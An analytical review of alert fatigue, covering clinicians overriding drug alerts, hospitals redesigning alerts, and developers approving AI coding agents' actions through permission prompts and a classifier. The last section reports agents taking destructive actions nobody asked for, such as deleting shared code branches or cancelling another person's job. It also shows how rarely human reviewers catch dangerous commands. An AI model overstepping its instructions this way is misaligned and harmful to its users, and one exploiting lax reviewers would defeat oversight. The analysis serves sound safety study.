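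Whether a doctor should follow such alerts depends on what is at stake. Let B be the benefit of following a true alert and C the cost of following a false one, such as switching a patient to a less effective antibiotic for no reason. If she has no way to tell true alerts from false ones, she should follow them when PPV × B is greater than (1 − PPV) × C, or equivalently when:

PPV > C / (B + C)

If preventing a serious bleed does 50 times as much good as a needless switch does harm, the threshold for following an alert is a 1/51, or about 2%, chance that it is true. A doctor should then follow every alert at the hospital where 15% are true, even though most are false. Where 1.8% are true, she could reasonably ignore them all, and her acceptance rate would be zero even if she had lost no attention. She would have lost attention if she kept ignoring alerts after the software improved, or if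 she missed a true alert that a glance at the chart would have confirmed.

In the laboratory, people often respond to alarms about as often as the alarms prove true, instead of following either of these all-or-nothing strategies. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched probabilities in this way, and the other 10% or so responded to all of the alarms or to none.

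Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If 30% of alarms are true and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a person who ignores every alarm is right 70% of the time. Responding to a random 30% lowers that to 58% (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7), because most of the alarms she responds to are false.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, found that some apparent matching comes from averaging. They asked 56 students to run a simulated chemical plant, doing arithmetic while an alarm system checked containers for faults. Between 10% and 90% of the alarms were true, depending on the group, and the students could not check them. In groups where at most half the alarms were true, the average response rate rose roughly in line with the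 PPV, as matching would predict. But 35 of the 56 students responded to nearly every alarm or ignored nearly every one. If half of a group responds to every alarm and the other half responds to none, the average response rate is 50%, although nobody is matching. A clinic's average acceptance rate could hide the same kind of split.

The experiment also bears on whether people respond to the number of alarms or to their reliability. Manzey and colleagues gave every group the same detector, which caught 80% of faults and wrongly flagged 40% of good containers, and changed only how common the faults were. The groups with more reliable alarms therefore also got more of them. These rates imply about 42 alarms per 100 containers in the group where 10% of alarms were true, and 73 in the group where 90% were true. By the second half of the experiment, students in the first group responded to only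 about 16% of alarms, while those in the second responded to almost all. The larger number of alarms could still have done some harm that their higher reliability concealed, but over a session this short, reliability mattered far more.

### When people can check

Doctors usually have the patient's chart in front of them, so they can check an alert more easily than those students could. In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let 80 other students check whether an alarm was true. A check took about eight seconds, during which they could not do the arithmetic. The students checked most alarms even when 90% were false, and they decided correctly on 98% of those alarms. Of the 32 students with the least reliable alarms, only two ignored more than half. In a third experiment, where a check took about 14 seconds, only 3 of 60 students ignored more than 80% of their alarms.

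So most of the students who ignored unreliable alarms were probably not worn out by them. They had no other information to act on, and others in their position paid attention once they could check the alarms. That attention reduced their other work, since students with unreliable alarms completed about 19% fewer arithmetic orders when they could check than when they couldn't. In a fourth experiment, the extra workload of a third task did affect how students dealt with alarms they could check, which gives some support to the overload account.

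The students' behaviour makes it harder to argue that doctors override nine drug alerts in ten without looking merely because most are false. Doctors may look and be right to override, may already know what the chart says, or may be too busy to look. They may also differ from the students, who spent only an hour in a laboratory and were earning a bonus for good decisions, because years of alerts have worn them down. The experiments don't show which of these explanations is correct.

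False alarms can also harm performance while people are still paying attention. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students steer with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures. For one group, an alarm announced all 40 failures but also sounded falsely 32 times, so 56% of its alarms were true. These students eventually agreed with 93% of the true alarms but took an average of 1.69 seconds to respond to them, compared with 0.41 seconds in a group whose alarm was always right. They were also worse at telling failures from normal readings than students who had no alarm.

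Their steering was also worse, even while the alarm was silent. Dixon and colleagues infer that participants were diverting attention to the gauge during those periods and double-checking it after an alarm, which is nearly the opposite of becoming numb to alarms. The clinical equivalent would be a doctor who conscientiously investigates every alert and has less attention left for the patient. This problem would not show up in her override rate.

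However, this experiment does not separate the effect of false alarms from the effect of more frequent alarms. The students with false alarms heard 72 alarms and those with the perfect system heard 40, and Dixon and colleagues mention the extra interruptions as a possible explanation. Each group also had only about eight students.

Ancker and colleagues draw on this kind of research when they suggest that repeated alerts are often equivalent to false alarms. The comparison is reasonable for drug alerts at renewal, but it works less well for a repeated flu reminder, which is usually still correct because the patient hasn't had the vaccine. The doctor learns nothing new from the reminder, but it gives her no reason to think the system is unreliable.

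### An alert that doctors could not simply dismiss

If doctors override too many warnings, a hospital can make overriding harder. Strom and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, published in 2010, which ran at two teaching hospitals in Philadelphia from August 2006 to February 2007. The trial targeted a dangerous drug combination, warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Clinicians in one group faced a "nearly hard stop" when they tried to prescribe both. They had to call the pharmacy to continue, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned the prescriber to express concern, according to the blog post *The CPOE patient safety dogma is gradually coming apart at the seams* (2010).

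The hard stop had a large effect. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, reports that some 8,826 prescriptions produced 342 alerts. Clinicians facing the hard stop gave up the order after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%), compared with 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group. The adjusted odds ratio for reordering the drug was 0.12, with an interval of 0.045 to 0.33. Because chance decided which clinicians faced the stop, this is much stronger evidence of cause than anything in the New York records. But the stop blocked orders whether or not clinicians read the warning, so the trial doesn't show that they paid more attention to it.

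The university's review board ended the trial after six months because four patients in the hard-stop group did not get one of the drugs when they needed it. Penn Medicine says that none of the four were harmed. But Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the stop "worked extremely well, but putting it in place actually hurt people". These accounts conflict unless Strom counted the delay itself as harm.

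The delays also show a weakness in the trial's measure of success. The researchers counted a response as "desired" if the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes. A patient who needed the antibiotic and went without it would normally count as a success, as would one whose clinician reordered it after 15 minutes.

The Rotterdam researchers used a different standard for almost the same decision. One of their 13 alerts concerned this antibiotic, under the name co-trimoxazole, and a close relative of warfarin. Their criteria recommended another antibiotic but allowed the combination if the doctor monitored clotting often and adjusted the dose. They found no wrong actions among the 17 residents whose handling of this alert they judged. In Philadelphia, a doctor who kept both drugs and arranged the same monitoring would have counted as a failure. Some of the 86.5% of control-group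 orders that went ahead may therefore have been good ones.

A rough calculation can compare the hard stop's harm with its benefit. If clinicians in the hard-stop group had behaved like the control group, they would have given up about 26 orders instead of 111, so the stop prevented about 85. Four treatments were delayed, or about one for every 21 orders prevented. If a delay were as bad as a serious bleed, the stop would have had to prevent at least one serious bleed per 21 prevented orders to break even. If a delay were a tenth as bad, one per 210 would be enough. With only 342 alerts, the trial was far too small to measure differences in bleeding of that size, and four delays are too few to estimate their rate precisely.

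The same calculation would favor a stop much more strongly for an order that is almost never right, such as the thousandfold digoxin overdose, because the stop would delay necessary treatment for hardly anyone. Warfarin with this antibiotic is a harder case because a few patients need both, and a stop blocks doctors who have thought about the combination along with careless ones.

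## Studies of hospitals that cut, ranked or redesigned their alerts

Hospitals often reduce the number of alerts their clinicians see, which none of the experimenters did. If a large number of alerts wears clinicians down, they should respond better to the alerts that remain after a cut. They did at some hospitals, but only modestly, and at others nothing improved. Nearly all of this evidence comes from before-and-after studies, which compare clinicians' responses in the months on either side of a change and are easy to misread.

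### How acceptance can rise when nobody changes

When a hospital changes its alerts, other things usually change too. Over any five months, new residents arrive, the software gets updates and the mix of patients shifts, and each of these can affect how often clinicians accept an alert.

Hospitals also tend to act when the figures look worst, which makes their results prone to regression to the mean. Suppose clinicians accept an alert 10% of the time on average, but chance moves the monthly figure between 6% and 14%. A committee that acts after a month at 6% will probably see a better figure the next month whatever it does. A long baseline and a large number of alerts reduce this risk.

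Neither precaution helps with the composition effect, which arises because hospitals usually remove the alerts that clinicians accept least. Suppose doctors see 1,000 alerts a month and accept 20% of the 200 serious ones and 1% of the 800 minor ones. They accept 48 in all, or 4.8%. If the hospital switches off the minor alerts and the doctors behave as before, they accept 40 of the remaining 200, or 20%. The acceptance rate has roughly quadrupled, although the doctors are paying no more attention and are acting on eight fewer alerts.

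More generally, let R be the old acceptance rate, s the share of alerts the hospital removes, and r the rate at which clinicians used to accept the removed ones. If behaviour stays the same, the new rate is:

R(new) = (R − s × r) / (1 − s)

This figure is higher than R whenever r is lower than R. A rise in acceptance therefore suggests better attention only if the new rate exceeds this figure, or if the rise appears among alerts that the hospital did not change.

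In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore stopped showing drug interaction alerts of intermediate severity and kept the severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before the change with the five months after. The share of medication orders that set off any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, and the share of those orders that clinicians then cancelled rose by about 40%, from 5.3% to 7.4%. But multiplying out the figures gives about 3,280 cancelled orders in the first period and 2,910 in the second, so clinicians acted on fewer alerts than before.

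The researchers also looked at orders that set off only one alert, where they could tell which alert the clinician was answering:

| Type of alert | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 398 of 19,217 (2.1%) | 175 of 4,461 (3.9%) |
| Duplicate drug | 1,429 of 18,544 (7.7%) | 1,799 of 23,290 (7.7%) |
| Drug allergy | 486 of 2,274 (21.4%) | 394 of 2,199 (17.9%) |

Acceptance of interaction alerts nearly doubled, but the hospital's data for the first period did not separate intermediate alerts from severe ones. If clinicians had accepted 1.5% of the intermediate alerts, the formula would produce the whole rise even if they treated severe alerts the same way in both periods. The researchers acknowledge that comparing only severe alerts might have shown no difference.

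The other two rows are a better test of attention, because the hospital did not change the alerts they cover. Acceptance of duplicate-drug alerts stayed the same and acceptance of allergy alerts fell slightly, although the researchers had hoped both would rise. The cut may have been too small to bring relief, since clinicians at Bayview still had plenty of reason to distrust their alerts. Duplicate-drug alerts made up 77% of the single alerts that remained, and the software made no exception for drugs that doctors routinely order more than once a day.

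### Responses to the alerts that remained

The best evidence that removing alerts improves attention comes from pharmacists at a children's hospital. *Optimization of drug-drug interaction alert rules* (Simpao et al., 2014) describes how the hospital retired irrelevant interaction alerts in three rounds. The pharmacists' median alert rate fell from 58.7 to 25.1 per 100 orders. They also overrode fewer of the interaction alerts that the hospital had not modified, 85.7% compared with 93.1% before.

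The retired alerts are not in either of those percentages, so the rise in acceptance cannot be due only to dropping them from the count. The change is also larger than it looks, since the share of alerts that pharmacists did not override doubled from about 7% to 14%. Simpao and colleagues used an interrupted time series, which compares the trend before each change with the trend after it. This helps to separate the effect of a change from an improvement already under way, but the method cannot rule out the effect of something else that happened at the same time, such as new training for pharmacists.

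The abstract gives this result only for pharmacists. Prescribers' alerts fell much less, from 19.7 to 15.1 per 100 orders, so they are a weaker test in any case. It is also unclear whether the pharmacists' extra responses were correct. The hospital recorded no serious safety events connected with the retired alerts, which is reassuring, but such events are so rare that a few years without one would be only weak evidence that retiring the alerts was safe.

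Prescribers did accept a slightly higher share of alerts after a change at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, where Wong and colleagues reviewed the intensive care overrides. The hospital's new commercial software sorted drug interaction alerts into three tiers of severity. In March 2016 the hospital hid the least severe tier unless a clinician asked to see it, which halved the number of interruptive interaction alerts. Wright, Aaron and colleagues (2018) found in *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* that outpatient clinicians then accepted 12.7% of the most severe alerts, up from 9.1%, and 9.2% of the middle tier, up from 6.9%.

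Because Wright and colleagues report each tier separately, the hidden alerts did not inflate these rates. The earlier figures give little sign that clinicians were already improving with practice, although they had started using the software only the previous June. In the first six months, they accepted 8.4% of alerts in the most severe tier and 7.5% in the middle tier. In the six months before the change, which overlapped with that period, one rate was slightly higher and the other was lower.

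The improvement may have come from the way the software displayed alerts rather than from reduced fatigue. When a clinician signed a batch of orders, all the alerts appeared together, and one click could dismiss them all. With the minor alerts hidden, a serious alert would more often have appeared by itself, where it was harder to miss. That would be a good reason to remove minor alerts even if alert fatigue did not exist. Whatever the cause, the gain was small, since clinicians still overrode 87 of every 100 alerts in the most severe tier.

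Earlier attempts had mixed results. The Bayview researchers cite two other hospital projects that reduced alerts and found no change in the percentage accepted.

Some hospitals have measured only whether interruptions fell. *Reducing Interruptive Alert Burden Using Quality Improvement Methodology* (Chaparro, Hussain and colleagues, 2020) describes a project at Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio that cut interruptive alerts from 7,250 a week to 4,400. These were mostly reminders and warnings outside the usual drug checks. The hospital had nearly 170 such alerts, but 25 accounted for 90% of the interruptions, so the team worked on those. Many had simple faults. Radiologists and pathologists were getting reminders about tasks they had no part in, because the software classed them as physicians. One alert had appeared several hundred times for a single patient because it would stop only when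 a nurse completed a form, and doctors couldn't tell this from the screen.

Chaparro and colleagues do not report whether clinicians paid more attention to the remaining alerts, but in two cases they checked whether care suffered, which is more useful than another override rate. One of the 25 alerts told clinicians to review the tobacco history of patients aged 13 and over. After the hospital switched it off, clinicians reviewed tobacco histories as often as before.

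### Ranking alerts by severity

Instead of removing minor alerts, a hospital can make the serious ones look and behave differently. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, compared two teaching hospitals that used the same service to check for interactions. One displayed the alerts according to their severity and the other did not. The researchers analysed 71,350 alerts from a year beginning in February 2004:

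| Severity of alert | Accepted with ranking | Accepted without ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderate | 29% | 10% |
| All alerts | 29% | 10% |

The 100% acceptance rate is not evidence of attention, because the hospital with ranked alerts used a hard stop for the most severe interactions and clinicians could not go ahead. The moderate alerts are a fairer comparison because clinicians could override them at both hospitals. They accepted nearly three times as many where the alerts were ranked.

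Ranking may not fully explain the higher acceptance. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a slide presenting the same comparison, attributes it to fewer interruptive alerts at the hospital with ranking. The two hospitals also had different doctors and patients, and the displays were not assigned at random.

Where alerts were not ranked, clinicians accepted 34% of the most severe alerts and 10% of the moderate ones, even though the display did not distinguish between them. They must have been reading at least some of the alerts, or already have known which combinations were dangerous.

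At Brigham and Women's, the ranking became weaker when the hospital changed its software in 2015. The old system blocked the most dangerous drug combinations, interrupted clinicians and asked them for a reason for the middle tier, and showed a line of text on the ordering screen for the mildest. The new system interrupted clinicians for all three tiers, which differed only in colour, icon and label. Wright and colleagues found that interruptive interaction alerts rose from about 2 per 100 orders to 11. Clinicians accepted 7.5% of middle-tier alerts, down from 29.3%, and only 8.4% of the most severe alerts, which they could now override. These two rates were similar, so the colours and labels seem to have had little effect.

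The new software also had a longer list of interactions, many of them less important, which by itself would have lowered acceptance. Wright and colleagues therefore compared drug pairs that set off an alert in both systems. These are four of the pairs, over six months with each system:

| Drug pair | Accepted in the old system | Accepted in the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Citalopram and omeprazole | 212 of 716 (29.6%) | 158 of 1,773 (8.9%) |
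| Amlodipine and simvastatin | 125 of 608 (20.6%) | 139 of 2,391 (5.8%) |
| Ciprofloxacin and warfarin | 133 of 419 (31.7%) | 61 of 341 (17.9%) |
| Levofloxacin and warfarin | 71 of 265 (26.8%) | 16 of 161 (9.9%) |

The acceptance rate fell for every pair, but probably for different reasons. Clinicians accepted slightly more amlodipine alerts than before, and the rate fell only because the alert appeared four times as often. Perhaps the new software repeated it at renewals. The two warfarin pairs are more worrying, because their rate fell even though those alerts became less frequent. Clinicians accepted 77 of them, down from 204.

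Wright and colleagues think that how the alerts fitted into clinicians' work probably mattered most. The old system warned doctors as soon as they chose a drug, while the new one waited until they had filled in the order and were ready to sign. The new system also let them dismiss several alerts at once without giving a reason. With so many differences, the study cannot isolate the effect of ranking. But halving the interaction alerts the following year raised acceptance of the middle tier only to 9.2%, compared with 29.3% under the old system. Volume may still partly explain the remaining gap, since the hospital still had almost three times as many interruptive interaction alerts as under the old system. Even so, I expect a hospital in this position to gain more from showing the alert earlier and separately from the others than from deleting more alerts.

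Ranking also requires knowing which alerts are serious. According to Wright and colleagues, experts agree about the most and least dangerous interactions but disagree about many in between. The Bayview researchers cite a study in which an alert's official severity was unrelated to how many clinicians thought the hospital could safely turn it off.

### Passive displays and alerts that come back

A display that stays on the screen might remind clinicians without interrupting them. Duke Health, a hospital and clinic network in North Carolina, tried this with an alert that asked outpatient staff to record how each patient preferred to learn about their care. The alert appeared in a section of the record that staff could choose to open, and it popped up if they tried to close the record without responding. In February 2020, Duke kept the pop-up and added a yellow banner in a sidebar that stayed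 visible as staff moved through the record.

Douthit, Musser and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at the “Right” Format for Clinical Decision Support*, compared the 19 weeks before and after the change. Recorded appearances of the alert, or firings, rose from 1.12 to 4.92 per patient. Staff clicked through to the form 0.67 times per patient in both periods, so clicks per firing fell from 60% to 14%. That drop came entirely from the extra firings, though on its own it would look like a collapse in attention. Douthit and colleagues suspect that many of the firings were just the banner refreshing as staff moved around the record.

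The banner does not seem to have helped. Staff completed 58% of the required assessments before the change and 40% after it. But the pandemic reached American clinics within weeks of the banner's introduction, and Douthit and colleagues warn against drawing any causal conclusion. The same pop-up appeared at the end of the visit in both periods, which also makes the steady number of clicks less informative.

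Wake Forest's cancer clinics used repetition more deliberately. When staff opened a patient's record, an alert asked them to screen the patient for smoking. If they postponed the alert, it returned after 10 minutes or when they next opened the record. A second alert prompted the doctor to discuss quitting. Both also had a passive version in another part of the record. Chen, Cutrona and colleagues followed the alerts for a year in *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* (2023).

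The alerts appeared 2.7 and 2.1 times for each time staff completed them. Postponing did not save time. Staff spent an average of 52 seconds per visit postponing the screening alert and 53 seconds completing it. For the discussion alert, postponing took 67 seconds and completing took 50. These are totals for a visit, so each postponement may have been quick, but the alert kept coming back. The averages also come from partly different visits, and staff may have postponed more often when they were busy or the patient's case was complicated.

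Staff completed the interruptive version of the screening alert in 84.7% of the visits where they said they had done the screening. This is a share of completions, not a response rate. The interruptive version appeared as soon as staff opened the record, so the passive one had little chance to prompt anyone first. The figure therefore doesn't show that interruptions work better than passive displays, although people often quote figures like it as evidence of that.

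The completion rate stayed stable over the year, which counts against the idea that people inevitably tire of an alert within months. It is harder to tell whether the alert improved care. Staff marked the screening as complete in 2,817 visits, but Chen and colleagues found results in the expected part of the record for only 1,647, leaving at least 1,170 visits without results there. Some staff may have recorded them elsewhere, while others had presumably learned which button dismissed the alert. The discussion alert showed a similar gap. Doctors responded to it without postponing in 87% of visits but referred patients to the clinic for quitting in only 2%, though some patients were not ready to quit.

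Nationwide Children's tried the opposite approach with a reminder to sign admission orders. It silenced the reminder for an hour after each appearance and let consulting physicians dismiss it permanently, which is close to what Ancker and colleagues proposed for repeated alerts. The share of orders signed within 24 hours fell slightly. However, Chaparro and colleagues report that the fall came after the initial changes, the first of which was a redesign of the reminder, so the silencing may not have caused it. A hospital could test this by limiting the reminder in half its wards without changing its design.

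### Filtering by what is known about the patient

A more selective approach is to keep an alert but suppress it for patients who do not need it. The review *Optimizing Hospital Electronic Prescribing Systems* describes a children's hospital in Tennessee that cut interruptive interaction alerts by 40%, partly by using data from patients' records to filter them. Judging such a filter also requires knowing what share of true warnings it removes.

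Allergy alerts are obvious candidates for suppression because many patients have safely taken the drug that triggers the alert. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, the 2026 study of alerts at a large hospital in Alabama, found that 70% of the 101,492 alerts concerned a drug the patient had received before. In 52% of all the alerts, the patient had received the drug after the allergy was recorded. The researchers suggest that the hospital could suppress between 52% and 70% of its allergy alerts.

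The two filters differ on about 18,600 alerts, where the patient had received the drug before somebody recorded the allergy but not since. In some of those cases, the earlier dose may have caused the reaction, and the wider filter would then silence the alert for patients who need it. The narrower filter avoids this by requiring a dose after the allergy was recorded, although even that does not prove that the patient tolerated the drug. The researchers assumed tolerance and did not check for reactions.

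They also did not count the true warnings that either filter would remove. The nearest available figure is the number of alerts that clinicians accepted, which was 1,074 for the whole year. Of these, 718 (total alerts minus overrides) concerned a drug the patient had received before. The wider filter would therefore remove 70% of all alerts and 67% of the accepted ones, which is only slightly better than deleting 70% of the alerts at random. If clinicians accepted alerts at the same rate in the narrower group, that filter would remove about 530 accepted alerts.

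The filter may still be sound, because when clinicians override nearly every alert, the few they accept may be a poor guide to which ones were right. But somebody should read the charts behind those 718 alerts, a manageable number, before a hospital switches them off. The researchers also propose milder options, such as showing the patient's history with the drug inside the alert or replacing the pop-up with a passive notice. They would exempt drugs such as vancomycin, which can cause a reaction in patients who tolerated it earlier.

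Hospitals have wanted to limit alerts about the QT interval to the drugs that most clearly lengthen it. The Bayview researchers cite a study by van der Sijs and colleagues in which the remaining alerts would have identified fewer than half of the patients at risk of a dangerous heart rhythm, and would have been no more likely to be right than the full set.

Hospitals could also train a machine-learning model to predict which alerts are useless. Such models usually learn from clinicians' past responses, and the Alabama researchers warn that they could perpetuate poor decisions. In the outpatient alerts that Nanji and colleagues reviewed, clinicians overrode the kidney alerts far more often than the duplicate-drug alerts, but the reviewers judged most of the kidney overrides to be mistakes. A model trained on those overrides would tend to silence the kidney alerts first. Training the model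 on expert verdicts would avoid this, but it would require far more chart review than most hospitals do, and a model trained at one hospital may not work at another.

The Alabama researchers suggest that large language models could search clinical notes for signs that a patient reacted to an earlier dose. That would address the main weakness of their filter, but they know of no study that has used these models to decide which alerts to suppress for a particular patient.

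## Measurements of people approving AI agents' actions

Hospitals have counted overridden alerts for more than twenty years, but researchers have only recently begun to measure how people respond to approval prompts from AI agents. Most of the measurements concern programmers. The largest set comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic published its main results while promoting an automated replacement for the prompts. Independent researchers have run surveys and a smaller experiment, in which people refused far more of the actions they should have refused than people did in Anthropic's measurements.

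### What coding agents ask permission to do

A programmer asks a coding agent to do a task, such as fixing a failing test, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs shell commands. Shell commands are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer, from listing files to erasing them. When Anthropic introduced an alternative in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code's default was to read and search files without asking, but to ask for approval before every file edit and shell command.

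Most commands are harmless, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes exceptions adapted from the company's incident log. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of the code. The agent tried to delete branches from the shared server, though the user may have wanted to remove only the copies on his own machine. Another user asked an agent to cancel a job, and it picked the one with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Such commands are hard to judge from an approval prompt because they look like reasonable steps towards what the user asked for.

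*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) uses logs of almost 18,000 agent sessions from developers who agreed to share them. The agents took about 2 million actions in response to 229,000 user messages, or roughly 110 actions per session. More than 45% of the actions were shell commands, so a developer who approved each shell command would get about 50 prompts in an average session, plus more for file edits. A few very long sessions probably raise that average, and many developers switch some of the prompts off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) quotes a developer who felt that the prompts defeated the purpose of a fast agent because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

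### What Anthropic's usage records contain

Anthropic's engineering post reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) put the figure at 97%. Anthropic suggests that many users click through by reflex. But newer models had come into use between the two posts, and users should approve more often when an agent makes fewer bad proposals. Some users had also moved to auto mode, in which a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and risky) makes most of the decisions, so the people who still answered prompts in August may have differed from those who answered them earlier.

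Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of single actions, so they don't automatically approve whatever the agent proposes. But the gap doesn't show that they read plans more carefully. A plan contains many choices that a developer might want to change, and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for a better one. A single action, such as running the tests, gives them much less to object to.

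Many users have arranged to see fewer prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had a rule letting some shell commands run without asking, and this share was growing by about a percentage point a week. Anthropic says that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete files or run commands itself. It is unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those who had written a rule. About 62% had ever turned off the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks turned off.

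The approval rate excludes actions that these users have allowed in advance. A developer who allows all Python programs may read her few remaining prompts carefully while hundreds of actions run without her seeing them. Her rule also removes routine prompts that she would almost always have approved, so her approval rate should fall if she judges the rest as before. This is the reverse of the composition effect in the hospital studies. The overall approval rate rose even as such rules became more common. This is some reason to suspect that users had become less careful, but better agents could also have raised the rate.

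### Why a high approval rate proves little

What matters for safety is the catch rate, the share of dangerous actions that a reviewer refuses. The approval rate says almost nothing about it when dangerous actions are rare. Let d be the share of actions that are dangerous, c the catch rate, and f the share of safe actions that the reviewer refuses for other reasons. Then:

approval rate = 1 − d × c − (1 − d) × f

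Suppose one action in a thousand is dangerous. Over 10,000 prompts, four reviewers might have these results:

| Reviewer | Safe actions refused | Dangerous actions refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 0 of 9,990 | 10 of 10 | 99.9% |
| Approves everything | 0 of 9,990 | 0 of 10 | 100% |
| Often redirects the agent, catches every danger | 300 of 9,990 | 10 of 10 | 96.9% |
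| Often redirects the agent, catches no danger | 300 of 9,990 | 0 of 10 | 97.0% |

The perfect reviewer has a higher approval rate than Claude Code's users. The last two reviewers both match the 97% approval rate that Anthropic reports, although one catches every dangerous action and the other catches none.

Developers often stop an agent for reasons other than danger. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working. About 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, 51% said it had changed more than they requested, and only 34% said it was about to run a risky or destructive command. If developers refuse prompts for similar reasons, a rise or fall in the approval rate mostly reflects how well the agent understands its instructions.

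### One dangerous command per session

To measure a catch rate, researchers have to know which actions are dangerous. Anthropic therefore used planted test prompts, which show a dangerous action that will not be run. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study and used Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. They knew the researchers were evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with those of the auto mode classifier on the same commands.

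The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused 6 that it allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
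| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

With this many testers, the 13.6% is fairly precise (the 95% confidence interval is about 11.5% to 15.7%). The testers and the classifier reviewed the same commands, which makes the comparison fairer than one between different sets of users. The table suggests that testers like these would add little as a second check. If they had reviewed only the commands the classifier allowed, they would have caught 6 of the 116 dangerous ones, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

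If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16 of those 116 commands. They caught fewer because they tended to miss the same commands as the classifier. They refused 14.6% of the commands it blocked and 5.2% of those it allowed. A gap that large would be unlikely to occur by chance if every command were different. But Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used, and a few hard-to-judge commands shown to many testers could have produced most of the gap.

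Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused ordinary commands. If they refused 13% of those too, they weren't distinguishing safe commands from dangerous ones. If they refused 3%, like Claude Code's users, they were over four times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a safe one, and some of them must have been reading the prompts. The classifier's score has the same limitation, since a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%, but Anthropic measured its mistakes on safe commands separately.

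### How much fatigue could explain

The testers caught the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in the session and about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's catch rate stayed level. The testers' decline looks like the one the clinical researchers hoped to measure, and unlike an override rate, a catch rate measures mistakes.

A lower catch rate among testers who had seen more prompts would be strong evidence of fatigue if the dangerous command had appeared at a random point for each tester, but Anthropic does not say that it did. If the command appeared after a set amount of time, testers who clicked quickly would have seen more prompts by then, and they may have been careless from the start. For example, suppose 60% of testers were careful and caught 25% of dangerous commands, while the other 40% were hasty and caught 5%. The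 average catch rate would be 17%. If only the hasty testers reached 50 prompts before the command appeared, the catch rate after 50 prompts would be 5%, even though nobody had become less attentive.

It is also unclear how many testers were in the late group, which had the 5% refusal rate. If no group's refusal rate exceeded 17%, the overall rate of 13.6% means that the late group included at most about 28% of testers, or 300 people, who would have refused about 15 dangerous commands. A drop to 5% among 300 people would be hard to attribute to chance, but among 60 people it would depend on three refusals.

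Even if fatigue caused the whole decline, it explains few of the mistaken approvals. If every tester had caught dangerous commands at the early rate of 17%, they would have caught about 179 instead of 143, preventing 36 of the 910 mistaken approvals, or 4%. Limiting sessions to a few prompts would not have prevented the other 96%.

Some testers may have arrived with a habit of approving prompts, as the Rotterdam residents had probably brought their alert fatigue from the wards. If that habit counts as fatigue, fatigue could explain a catch rate that was low from the first prompt, but other explanations are at least as plausible. The testers were paid to complete a coding task in an environment where they had no files of their own to lose, so they had little reason to study each command. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions on permissions, 82.2% said they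 were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Approving a destructive command can be sensible in such an environment, and the testers may have assumed they were in one.

Some testers may also have read the command and not understood it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a similar failure among 36 people overseeing agents' work. They ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about as confident on tasks where they missed defects as on those where they found them. Reducing the number of prompts will not help people who check carefully but check the wrong things.

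The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of dangerous commands a developer would catch in her own project, where a mistake could destroy a week's work. I expect she would catch more, though perhaps not enough to make the prompts a reliable safeguard. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems (the ones customers are using), which suggests it expects them to catch more than 13.6% of the dangers.

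### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026. A model graded how serious the harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This result avoids one weakness of the experiment because these users had their own projects to protect.

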